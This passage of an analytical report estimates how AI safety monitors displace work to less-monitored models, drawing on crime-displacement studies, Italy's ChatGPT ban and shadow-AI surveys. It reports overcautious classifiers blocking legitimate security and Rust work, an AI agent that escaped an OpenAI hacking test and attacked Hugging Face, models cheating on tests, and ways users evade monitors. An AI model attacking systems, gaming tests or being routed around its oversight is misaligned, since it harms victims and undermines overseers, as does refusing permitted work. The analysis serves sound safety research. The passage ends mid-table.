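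The 26% is the share of checks with some sign of displacement, not the share of crime that moved, which could be much smaller or larger. According to the centre's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, two reviewers recorded whether each check contained evidence "consistent with" displacement. Only 13 of the studies allowed Guerette and Bowers to compare the amount of crime that moved to nearby areas with the amount prevented. In those studies, less crime moved than was prevented, on average.

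The centre's guide is partly meant to help police answer critics, but it acknowledges that researchers may miss displacement. Offenders can move to a jurisdiction that provides no data, or switch to crimes that victims rarely report. Finding no displaced crime in the next street is therefore weak evidence that an offender hasn't switched to something like internet fraud.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

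On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later. The block had a clear start date, and programmers in neighbouring countries kept their access throughout, so researchers could compare them with Italian programmers before and after it began.

The most widely repeated result comes from a paper that its authors have since replaced. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) wrote that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the block. The figure refers only to the likelihood that users who listed an employer or other organisation would publish a finished software release on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The paper's broader measures of output showed no statistically significant change.

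The new version, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, over four working days before the ban and four after. It reports no significant overall effect on output, but less experienced users became slightly more productive.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks and found that the ban reduced productivity by 6.4%. Productivity fell by 15.2% among the least experienced users, the opposite of the earlier result. One paper counts the newer half of accounts as inexperienced and the other counts only the newest quarter, and a few days may be too short to see an effect on projects that take weeks. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to rely on either number alone.

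To measure displacement, it is more useful to ask whether Italians kept using ChatGPT. The easiest way to do so was through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a person's traffic through another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from the other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban, a method called *synthetic control*. On the first working day, searches about VPNs were 52 points above that estimate, and over the working week they averaged 21 points above it. Google scales its search figures separately for each country, so these points don't measure the share of Italians who were looking for a VPN.

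Searches for VPNs don't measure VPN use, and the researchers had no daily figures for that. They did have figures for Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. The number of Italians using Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by roughly 9%, while use of the ordinary entry points barely changed. This shows that some people did more than search, but it doesn't show how many of them were trying to reach ChatGPT or what share of ChatGPT's users they made up.

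Bonabi and colleagues tested whether developers had switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding tool that the ban didn't affect. Productivity fell by 5.2% on projects in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% on projects in languages it didn't. Switching would produce a gap in this direction, but the margins of error are too wide to tell the two figures apart. The researchers conclude that there was no evidence of substantial switching, which doesn't rule out that some developers switched.

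Their test for VPNs is less convincing. They repeated the analysis using only the first week of the ban, assuming few people would have set up a VPN by then, and got similar results. But VPN searches peaked on the first working day of that week. If many developers got around the ban immediately, the first week would be affected too.

The two papers also disagree about which other chatbots were available during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky state that Claude and Bard were still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues give later European launch dates for both. If the later dates are right, most Italians had no rival chatbot to switch to. People whose firm blocks one AI tool today have many alternatives, so evidence from the ban probably understates how easily they would switch.

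### Age checks on pornography sites

US state laws requiring pornography sites to verify visitors' ages provide a larger experiment of the same kind. The first took effect in January 2023, and *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) counts 25 states with active laws by January 2026. Because the laws started on different dates, an analyst can build a synthetic control for each state with a law from states that had none at the time.

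The analyst can then compare searches for a site that complies with the law, for sites that ignore it and for VPNs. If the first fell and the other two rose, people were probably looking for ways around the age check. If only the first fell, some people may have given up.

The largest sites' response complicates this design. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Aylo, the company that runs Pornhub, blocked all visitors in some states instead of checking their ages. A fall in searches for Pornhub there would reflect the loss of the whole site. Even adults who would have shown an ID had to go elsewhere, so the fall would be weak evidence of how people respond to an age check. A firm would make the same mistake if it shut down a coding agent and used the reaction to predict how engineers will respond to occasional blocks.

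VPNs can also distort the comparison. Someone in Texas who connects through California may appear in the data as a Californian. Their searches are then missing from the state with the law and may be counted in a comparison state, which makes the law look more effective than it was.

Reddit's adult forums would also make a poor comparison group, because the state laws don't reach Reddit and people could go there instead.

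Search data don't include age, which is their most important limit. The laws are meant to protect minors, but many adults also dislike uploading an ID. The people who shift to other sites could be mostly adults, in which case the law might have protected many minors, or they could include the minors as well.

### Communities that left Reddit

A website that bans a whole community can sometimes track it to its new site. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied two communities that moved from Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums, to websites of their own. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who believed that their looks condemned them to be single, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting.

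The researchers collected every available post for 120 days before and after each move. They fitted a straight line to daily activity in each period and measured the jump between the lines. Daily posts fell by 55% for r/The_Donald and by 73% for r/Incels from the average before the move. Both communities also attracted fewer newcomers.

The people who remained posted more often on average, mainly because casual members had dropped out rather than because the ban had provoked those who stayed. The researchers checked this by matching identical usernames on the old and new sites, which identified 8,651 people from r/The_Donald and 286 from r/Incels. These people had been unusually active on Reddit, and they typically posted less after moving, by about 43% for r/The_Donald and 31% for r/Incels.

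Hostility followed a different pattern. The researchers used software to score how toxic posts were, focusing on those that mentioned the groups each community was preoccupied with, such as Democrats or women. The toxic share of these posts rose by 42% after r/The_Donald moved, and the matched members also became more toxic. For r/Incels, neither measure of toxicity changed significantly. Matched members of both communities did use somewhat more hostile words.

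A smaller and angrier community could do more or less harm than the original. If posts about these groups fell in proportion to all posts, r/The_Donald's new site had 45% as many of them as the subreddit, and the toxic share was 1.42 times as high. The number of toxic posts about these groups would then have fallen by about 36%. But one person planning an attack could do more harm than thousands of rude posts, and the researchers say they can't tell whether making a community smaller but more toxic is worthwhile.

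This design measures activity at the destination, which the Italian studies could observe only indirectly. But it has no comparison group, so other events can affect the results. Activity on r/The_Donald's new site rose sharply after a police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020, though the main findings held when the researchers left out that period. The researchers also followed each community to only one new site. After the r/Incels ban, an older Reddit forum called r/Braincels reportedly became popular, and any posts that moved there would have counted as a reduction.

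It is also unclear whether the members of r/The_Donald became more hostile or stopped holding back. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the loss of Reddit's moderation could explain the rise, in which case the move revealed hostility that already existed.

### What makes people move

None of these studies was designed to test what causes displacement, but their results fit the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's explanation of crime displacement. The Center expects more displacement when offenders are strongly motivated, know of other places or methods, and have suitable opportunities nearby. Similarly, a blocked user is more likely to move elsewhere when they badly want the result, a close substitute exists, and switching takes little effort or money.

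The Italians who used a VPN had the closest possible substitute, since they got ChatGPT itself. Getting around the block was also easy, because programmers shared instructions online. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that it was harder at work, where many organisations prohibit VPNs and Tor on their devices. Members of the Reddit communities could reach a new website just as easily, but it was a poorer substitute because it lacked Reddit's huge audience.

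The Reddit study also gives some idea of the role of motive. The matched members of r/The_Donald averaged 127 posts in the 120 days before the move, compared with 37 for all members. In r/Incels the figures were 320 and 20. Very active people may be more likely to keep a username, which would exaggerate the gap, but the gap is consistent with the centre's view that career criminals look for another opportunity while casual shoplifters give up.

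A low overall rate of displacement can therefore be misleading, because the few who move may be the ones who meant serious harm.

At the software firm, the security testers are the most likely to move their work elsewhere. The firm should therefore calculate displacement separately for each kind of work, even though the smaller counts will make each estimate less certain.

The firm can also design a better test than the two-department comparison. It could log every team for a month, then turn on blocking for a randomly chosen half. With enough teams, random choice makes it unlikely that the blocked teams differ from the others in some important way. The firm should assign whole teams rather than individual engineers, because engineers who share a project can easily run commands for each other.

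The firm could count deletions on the storage server instead of trying to list every route, since the server can record deletions by agents, scripts and people. In the earlier example, it would have recorded 600 deletions from the blocked department before the change and 550 after, compared with the 660 the firm would have expected. That gives the same net reduction of 110, even if nobody knows that engineers were typing commands by hand. The count would still miss work on files copied to a private laptop and questions engineers put to another provider's model.

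## Estimating how many users leave for less-monitored AI models

The software firm can count deletions on its own storage server, but nobody keeps a similar record of work people move from a monitored AI model to an unmonitored one. Arguments about how often this happens usually start from one well-documented case in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face attack log

That month an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The intrusion left a log of more than 17,000 events. The security team wanted AI agents to read the log, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

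The team first tried frontier models, the most capable ones, which their developers host and monitor. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, which the providers' safeguards blocked because, in Hugging Face's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran the analysis on its own hardware with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Using AI agents to read the log, the team finished in hours what would usually take days.

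Hugging Face said the switch also kept attacker data and credentials on its own systems. For both reasons, it advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. But it also wrote, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and said it was sharing its experience with the providers.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attacker was a combination of its own models, which had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI had run the test without the classifiers that normally block such work. Because hosted models' monitors had blocked Hugging Face's investigation, OpenAI added the company to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which offers vetted defenders looser safeguards.

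The case is good evidence that a block can cause displacement, because the team tried the hosted models first and switched when they refused, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens. Hugging Face didn't name the models that refused, count the blocked requests or say how long the switch took. Hugging Face's business also includes hosting open-weight models, so it had the hardware and skills to change models during an emergency.

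Later accounts added details that the disclosure doesn't support. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, wrote that the company used the Chinese model to detect the attack, but Hugging Face mentions using GLM-5.2 only to analyse the log afterwards. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, claims that the switch delayed the response, but Hugging Face reports no delay. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or flag their accounts during an incident. His complaint is reasonable, though his company's business depends on open models.

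### Complaints and where the complainers went

Programmers were complaining about wrongful blocks before the Hugging Face incident. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, users reported a surge in false positives, and SC Media listed ordinary software development, computational biology and cybersecurity teaching materials among the blocked work. Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies, received similar reports. It acknowledged "a lot of false positives on legit code" in a support thread titled *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, and suggested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.6 instead.

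Fable 5 drew the same complaint in July. 24 Канал's *Anthropic не просто исправила Claude Fable, она его буквально уничтожила*, an article on a Ukrainian news site, collected reports that the service switched to the older Opus 4.8 when a file contained words such as "security", "unsafe" or "hook". In the programming language Rust, "unsafe" is an ordinary keyword, so a classifier that reacts to it will interrupt people writing ordinary Rust code. The reports come from Reddit users, and nobody has checked how many of the switches had another cause.

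The complaints continued through the autumn. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer described asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to his own product. It found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He could have applied for verified access, but he objected to waiting several business days, handing over an identity document and giving up his exemption from data retention. By contrast, Jeff Crume, an engineer at IBM, regards safeguards that may slow the work as part of the job.

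An angry customer may stay with the provider, and one who leaves may switch to another monitored model. Jarred Walton, a former Tom's Hardware writer, was running checks on software he was developing when Opus 5.5 began to refuse. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*, he switched to Opus 4.8 and carried on. Anthropic kept him as a customer and could still monitor his work. Someone who followed Cursor's advice and chose GPT-5 would have moved from Anthropic's monitoring to OpenAI's.

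Anyone counting departures therefore has to specify whose monitor the work escaped:

| Where the work moves | Provider's monitor | Employer's monitor |
|---|---|---|
| An older model from the same provider | Still covers it | Still covers it |
| Another company's hosted model | The new provider's covers it | Covers it if the firm approved the tool |
| A personal account with the same provider | Still covers it | Misses it |
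| An open-weight model on the firm's servers | Misses it | Covers it if the firm adds one |
| An open-weight model on a private laptop | Misses it | Misses it |

A single figure for "people who left" would mix different problems. A provider worried about weapons or hacking cares mostly about users moving to open-weight models. An employer worried about leaked customer records also cares about employees switching to personal accounts, even with the provider it already uses.

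### Leaving for price, confidentiality or control

Some people who run models on their own hardware would do so even if hosted models never refused anything. To estimate displacement caused by blocking, an analyst has to estimate how many of the users who left would have stayed without the blocks.

Security researchers give very different reasons for leaving monitored models in Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), an article on a French technology site. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, complained of inconsistent answers and of limits that changed almost daily, even inside the programmes for approved users. He thinks this pushes serious researchers toward downloadable models such as GLM. A researcher at a maker of smartphone components said that, outside Anthropic's programme, the tools become almost useless once they detect security work. Better classifiers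 might bring back both kinds of user.

Paolo Stagno, the technical head of CrowdFense, also dislikes the approval programmes, which he finds patronising. His team uses frontier models for reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) but searches for new vulnerabilities only on local models, because he fears that an undisclosed flaw could leak through a cloud service or end up in a future model's training data. Removing every refusal therefore wouldn't bring that work back to frontier models. A count of closed accounts would also miss users like Stagno's team, who leave for one task and stay for another.

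Distrust of the companies is another reason users leave. Lee (2026), a software and security engineer, argues for open-weight models in *Just say no to OpenAI and Anthropic* because he objects to the people who run the American laboratories and to their ambitions, which no change to a classifier would address. He also thinks many open-weight models are nearly as good.

Hugging Face is harder to classify. It initially sent the log to hosted models despite any confidentiality concerns, so the refusals caused the move. It then found that local analysis also protects credentials, and may prefer to work that way even if the refusals end. A temporary block can therefore cause a lasting departure, which a survey of people's current reasons would count under confidentiality.

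Price differences make it hard to tell from market figures how many users left because of safeguards. On 22 July 2026, CNA carried a Reuters report on fears that American safeguards could drive customers toward Chinese models. The report gives Hugging Face as its example and doesn't count other customers who moved. It also notes that Chinese open models cost less than American ones and nearly match them at coding. GLM-5.2 had climbed the usage charts since its June launch on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models. Some of that growth came before Hugging Face's refusals became public, and a chart position doesn't show what share of requests the model received.

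Even an exact market share wouldn't show how many users had switched. Suppose closed models handle 80 million requests a month and open models 20 million, and a year later they handle 105 million and 45 million. The open models' share has risen from 20% to 30%, but the whole rise could come from new customers who wanted something cheap, while every original customer kept using the same model. OpenRouter's figures would also leave out anyone who runs a model on their own hardware, as Hugging Face did.

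People have drawn firm conclusions despite the lack of numbers. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, responded to the case by arguing that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. The analyst Shrenik Kothari told Reuters that the safeguards give competitors an opening, but that simply removing them isn't the answer. Settling their disagreement would partly require knowing how many users leave and how many of those intend harm. There is even less evidence about the second group, although Cisco Talos observed one malicious user abandon a model that refused and finish the task on an uncensored one.

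### Surveys of unapproved AI at work

Employers who restrict AI tools face a similar problem, called *shadow AI*, in which staff use AI tools without the firm's approval. There are many surveys of shadow AI, mostly from companies that sell software for managing or securing workplace technology. Estimates of the share of workers who use unapproved tools range from about a fifth to three-quarters.

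Much of the variation between survey estimates comes from what each survey asked. Lenovo's survey of 6,000 employees found that between a fifth and a third use AI outside their IT department's control (Help Net Security, *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*). In BlackFog's survey of 2,000 British and American employees, 49% said they used AI tools their employer hadn't approved (Williams, 2026, *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*). In Resume Now's survey of 1,020 employees, 76% said they used AI tools they had found for themselves (HCAMag, *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*).

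The same Resume Now survey found that 41% of workers had received no AI tools, training or guidance from their employer, so a monitor on their employer's AI tools can't have driven them to other models. Fortune (2026) cites a report by the software company WalkMe in which 34% of workers didn't know which tools their employer had approved, so some answers about "unapproved" tools must be guesses.

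In PagerDuty's survey, two in three office professionals had used AI that they knew company policy didn't permit, according to TechRadar's *'Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability'*. But a written policy doesn't block access to a website, so the survey doesn't show how people react when a tool refuses their requests.

The office automation company Zapier came closest to asking about blocks, in a survey of 1,005 American workers at companies with at least 500 employees. Boston 25 News' *79% of workers have entered sensitive info like logins into AI* reports that 26% said their organisation restricts or blocks certain AI tools and that they had used a personal device or account to reach them anyway. It also reports that 24% had tried other workarounds, such as copying data into a personal tool or changing browser. The article says 50% have ignored restrictions, which matches the sum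 of these two figures. Adding them would count some people twice unless each respondent could choose only one answer.

The 26% is a share of all workers surveyed, including those whose employers block nothing. If, for example, 60% of respondents worked under restrictions, about 43% of that group used a personal device or account to get around them. Without knowing how many respondents worked under restrictions, a firm can't use the survey to predict how its own staff will react to a block.

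The most common reason people gave for using personal AI accounts for work was that they preferred their own tool's interface (53%), and 39% found it too difficult or slow to get a tool from their employer. A third said their employer's tools didn't fit their needs. This group might include people whose approved assistant kept refusing their requests, but it might equally include people who wanted a better image generator.

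Logged behaviour doesn't rely on people admitting what they did. KESQ's *Workers are quietly using unapproved AI tools at work* (2026) presents data from Vanta, a security compliance company, on more than 15,000 businesses. In 30 days, employees at the average customer reinstalled revoked tools more than 100 times. Products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor topped the list. This is strong evidence that removing a popular tool doesn't end the demand for it, but an average per company doesn't show how many people were involved. Ten employees who each reinstalled a tool ten times would produce the same number as 100 employees who did it once.

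These workers also went back to the tools their employer had taken away, so many of them probably remained under the AI provider's own monitoring. And an engineer whose monitor blocks one command in 250 has less reason to leave than workers who lost their tools altogether.

### Open-weight models exposed to the internet

Researchers at two security companies, SentinelOne and Censys, looked for unmonitored models directly by scanning the internet for computers running Ollama, a program that lets people run open-weight models on their own hardware. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to anyone online. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports that 293 days of scanning found 175,108 publicly accessible Ollama hosts in 130 countries.

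That total overstates the number in regular use. 36% of the hosts appeared in the scan only once, and about 23,000 persistent hosts generated most of the activity. The total also leaves out any computer whose owner kept Ollama's default setting, so it would miss a careful security researcher or criminal who moved to a local model.

The most quoted result concerns *system prompts*, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. According to a Reuters report published by Newsmax, the researchers could see these prompts for roughly a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of the visible ones could enable harmful activity, which is about 1.9% of all the models observed. The share with a harmful prompt could be higher, since the other three-quarters had hidden prompts or none that the scan could read. A prompt that could enable harm also doesn't prove that anyone used it for harm,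 and a model with no special instructions can still help someone steal.

SentinelOne found at least 201 hosts with a standard "uncensored" prompt that removes the model's safety instructions. Those owners clearly wanted a model that refuses less. The scan can't show whether a provider's model had ever refused them, because it records only what each host is running. The researchers also didn't compare the number of hosts before and after a provider tightened its safeguards. Most of the hosts presumably belong to people who like running their own software, and many ran small models that couldn't replace Fable 5 for difficult work.

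### Comparing users just above and just below the threshold

A provider could measure how its blocks affect later use of the service with data it already holds. Many classifiers give each request a score and block those above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, the monitor blocks a request that scores 0.81 but allows one that scores 0.79, though the first is hardly more suspicious and the people who sent them are probably much alike. If users whose requests scored just above the threshold later use the service less than those whose requests scored just below it, the block is the likely reason. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity* design.

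The provider would take users it had never blocked and find each one's first request with a score between 0.78 and 0.82. It would record whether each person was still active 30 days later, then fit one line through the results below 0.80 and another through those above. The gap between the lines at the threshold is the estimated effect:

effect of a block = share still active just above 0.80 − share still active just below 0.80

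The lines are needed because activity may change gradually with the score. For example, people who write security software may send more suspicious requests and also use the service more, whether or not the monitor blocks them.

Suppose there are 10,000 users on each side, and the retention lines reach the threshold at 90% from below and 87% from above. The block then caused about three in every 100 users to stop using the service, with a margin of error of nearly two percentage points. Without the comparison at the threshold, an analyst would see that 13% of blocked users had left and might blame the monitor for all of them, even though 10% would have left anyway.

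The three-point gap probably understates the effect, because the monitor will block some of the comparison users later in the month. If it blocks 40% of them, the share of users blocked differs by only 60 percentage points between the two groups. Assuming a block has the same effect whenever it comes, the estimate rises to 3 / 0.6, or five points.

Retries could bias the comparison, because a determined user may reword a blocked request until it scores 0.79. If the provider used that final score, it would put the most committed users in the group below the 0.80 threshold and overestimate the harm done by blocking. It should use the score of the first attempt, which the user made without knowing how close it was to the threshold. It should also check that the two groups were equally active beforehand and that scores don't bunch just below 0.80.

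Counting active customers is a crude measure, since a customer like Stagno's team can move its sensitive work elsewhere and keep its account. The provider should also count security requests separately. If overall use falls by 1% and security requests fall by 30%, customers are staying but moving some of their security work.

The provider can't tell from a fall in use where the work went. A blocked user may have dropped the task, done it by hand, switched to another hosted model or downloaded GLM-5.2. The provider could ask a random sample from both groups what they did next. Users with legitimate work have little reason to lie, but someone who wanted to attack a hospital wouldn't give a useful answer.

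The design also measures the effect only for borderline requests. Hugging Face's log, full of real attack commands, would presumably have scored far above any sensible threshold, and so would a serious attacker's requests. To measure the effect for such requests, the provider would have to let a random selection of them through, which it can't safely do. Deciding borderline requests at random would add almost no expected harm if the provider has set the threshold where blocking and allowing are expected to do equal harm.

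Developers could also estimate how many users left by checking who returns after a classifier changes. For example, Anthropic could check whether biologists who had left came back after it retrained its biology classifier in August 2026, and compare them with customers in a field the change didn't affect. Some would stay away because they had already bought hardware or grown used to another model, so the number who returned would be a minimum for the number who had left over the blocks.

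An employer can see which tools its staff open after a refusal, but the provider can't. Cisco Talos recommends that firms audit their refusal rate. It also describes a gateway that detects a hosted model's refusal and sends the same request to a smaller model under the firm's control. The gateway's log would record every request that moved because of a refusal, even though the firm remained a customer of the hosted service.

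The software firm could get a similar figure for people who switch by hand, as long as they use a local model on a machine whose activity the firm records. Its ten security testers receive about 3,000 wrongful blocks a month. Suppose they turn to the local model within ten minutes of 25% of those blocks and 5% of comparable requests that the monitor allowed. The 20-percentage-point difference suggests that blocking moved about 600 requests a month to the local model.

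## Adding up the total risk

To decide whether the monitor reduces harm, the software firm needs to know more than how many engineers switch it off or take their work to another model. A strict monitor that a quarter of engineers avoid might prevent more accidents than a mild one that almost everybody keeps. To compare the two, the firm has to estimate the *total risk* under each, which is the sum of the harm that still occurs in monitored work, in work done with the monitor off and in work that has moved elsewhere.

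### Accidents among ordinary users

For people who mean no harm, the total is:

R = (1 − b − m) × R_m + b × R_0 + m × R_e

Here b is the share of users who disable the monitor and m is the share who leave. R_m, R_0 and R_e are the expected harm if everyone worked with the monitor on, with it off, or elsewhere. Only their relative sizes matter, so we can set R_0 to 1. At the firm, R_0 = 1 represents the 100 harmful calls its agents make each month, or $1 million of damage at $10,000 a call.

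Suppose a strict monitor leaves 0.20 of the harm but 25% of users disable it, while a milder one leaves 0.35 and only 5% disable it. Suppose also, for now, that no users switch to another model.

| | Harm in monitored use | Harm with the monitor off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Milder | 0.95 × 0.35 = 0.3325 | 0.05 | 0.3825 |

The milder monitor has a slightly lower total, even though it lets through 75% more harm when it is on. The strict monitor's total is 0.20 + 0.80b, where b is its bypass rate. This equals the milder monitor's total of 0.3825 when b is about 23%, so the strict monitor is better only if its bypass rate stays below that. A rate of 25% is plausible, since that share of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode.

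The two monitors differ by $17,500 a month, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. The strict monitor's miss rate of 0.20 is close to the rate measured for auto mode, and the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Across that range, the strict monitor's total runs from 0.32 to 0.48. Measuring both monitors on more examples would help the firm more than debating which total is lower.

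Suppose the strict monitor also drives 10% of users to another model, while 25% still disable it. The total becomes 0.38 + 0.10 × R_e. If the moved work is as dangerous as unmonitored work at the firm, R_e is 1 and the total is 0.48.

R_e could be well below 1, because an agent on a private laptop probably can't reach the live database. It could also be higher, because some of the models people move to are easier to fool. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the safety company Gray Swan's tests of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised the most resistant model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Open-weight models were generally more vulnerable, but a closed model isn't necessarily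 safer. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a cheating rate of 62.8% on a test of whether models cheat to get a good score, compared with 0.8% for the best model.

Even if R_e were 3, the strict monitor's total would be 0.68, still lower than with no monitor. With these shares of users, the monitor would increase total risk only if the moved work were more than 6.2 times as dangerous as unmonitored work at the firm.

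In practice, bypassing alone can make a monitor worse than having no monitor. The formula doesn't account for this because it leaves the harm at 1 whenever the monitor is disabled. An engineer who bypasses the monitor by starting a session without permission prompts also loses the prompts, which would have stopped a few bad commands. The harm in that session is then higher than it was before the firm installed the monitor, so the firm should use a figure above 1 for it.

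### Who disables the monitor and who leaves

The formula assumes that the people who disable the monitor are as risky as everyone else. If the 25% who disable the strict monitor would cause half of the harm, that monitor's total rises from 0.40 to 0.60. If they would cause only a tenth of the harm, it falls to 0.28. The firm therefore needs to base b and m on each group's share of the potential harm, which could be very different from its share of the staff. It could roughly estimate these shares by giving more weight to engineers whose agents can delete production data.

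The users who leave could be the riskiest or the most careful. CrowdFense's researchers, who moved their most sensitive work to local models, are probably careful enough to have few accidents. An engineer who leaves because he is tired of waiting for approval may be careless in other ways too. The firm can check by comparing how often the agents of those who left and those who stayed made harmful calls during the month of logging, before anyone had a reason to leave.

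Leaving also ends the oversight that would have limited later harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes steps a developer can take only while people use its hosted model: check who its customers are, watch for misuse, enforce its rules and withdraw a dangerous model. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, it went back to the previous version. OpenAI couldn't roll back its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in this way, because people have their own copies.

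An employer similarly loses the chance to learn from accidents. If an agent deletes the wrong folder in a monitored session, the firm can read the log and change a permission to prevent a repeat. The firm learns nothing from the same accident on a private laptop, so R_e may stay high while R_m falls.

The firm may also be tempted to leave out some of R_e. If an engineer's private agent damages a stranger's server, the firm may never pay for the damage, so moving the work will look like an improvement in the firm's accounts, even though a regulator would count the damage in full.

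### Harm from people who intend it

A different formula suits people who misuse a model on purpose, because a block doesn't change what they want. If s is the share of blocked misusers who succeed in moving to another model, and r is the harm they do there relative to what they would have done here, then:

share of harm averted per block = 1 − s × r

With s = 0.6 and r = 0.5, the misusers who move do 30% of the original harm, so the block prevents 70%. Someone who rewords a request until the same monitor lets it through hasn't moved and counts toward the monitor's miss rate. The formula excludes anyone who went straight to an unmonitored model, because no block caused them to go there.

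The formula also assumes that the model would have helped if the monitor hadn't intervened. That is often untrue, because models refuse many harmful requests themselves. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that every monitor tested caught those requests more often than the ones the model would answer. Suppose a model would refuse 80 of 100 harmful requests by itself, and a monitor catches 76 of those 80 and 7 of the remaining 20. The monitor has caught 83% of the harmful requests, but only seven of those are requests the model would have answered. If blocking those seven averts 70% of their harm, the monitor has removed the equivalent of about five of the 20 harmful answers. This is less of a problem for monitors that check tool calls, because by then the agent has already decided to act.

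Even when the other model is weaker, r can be more than 1 if the user would have been caught on the monitored model. Suppose a thief plans 20 break-ins. If a hosted model allowed his requests but logged them, investigators would close his account after five break-ins. On an open-weight model he attempts all 20 with half the success rate, which does as much harm as ten break-ins on the hosted model. Then r is 2, and with s still at 0.6 the block increases the expected harm by 20%. This reasoning fails where a single success would be catastrophic, since nobody would let a person attempt five biological attacks in order to identify him.

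### How far open-weight models trail

The most useful public evidence on r is how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one capability score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date when the best model overall was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap between the two dates was four months, slightly more than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

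That test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up even if its score is slightly lower, as long as the difference is within the margin of error. When Epoch AI required a higher score, the gap grew to six months. Epoch AI says the true gap may be larger for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them to the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models.

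A newer estimate uses a different index and is close to Epoch AI's. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. A gap measured this way grows daily until a better open-weight model appears, so figures taken on release day make open-weight models look closer than they usually are.

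The gap seems to be wider for hacking. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It compares GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used on its attack log, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. The gap had narrowed, since open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

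GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, came out in August. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The analysis uses a different index from UK AISI's, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. UK AISI also warns against applying its result to other abilities, and a provider worried about biological weapons would need separate tests.

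### Turning a lag into an estimate of r

The value of r depends on what someone wants to do, as well as on how many months a model lags behind the best ones. A model that trails by six months can do nearly everything the best models could do six months ago, so r may be close to 1 for a thief who wants a convincing fake invoice. It may be close to 0 for someone who wants an attack that only the newest models can carry out. If 60% of the harm a monitor blocks needs only older abilities and the rest needs the newest ones, the average r is about 0.6.

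The same gap can also look large or small depending on what the tester counts. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3, an earlier model from Moonshot AI, with the American models that were best at hacking. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ExploitBench, one of the tests, asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine into working attacks. The American models' average ExploitBench score in the table comes from The Decoder, and the last column divides Kimi K3's result by theirs:

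| Result | Kimi K3 | Best American models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
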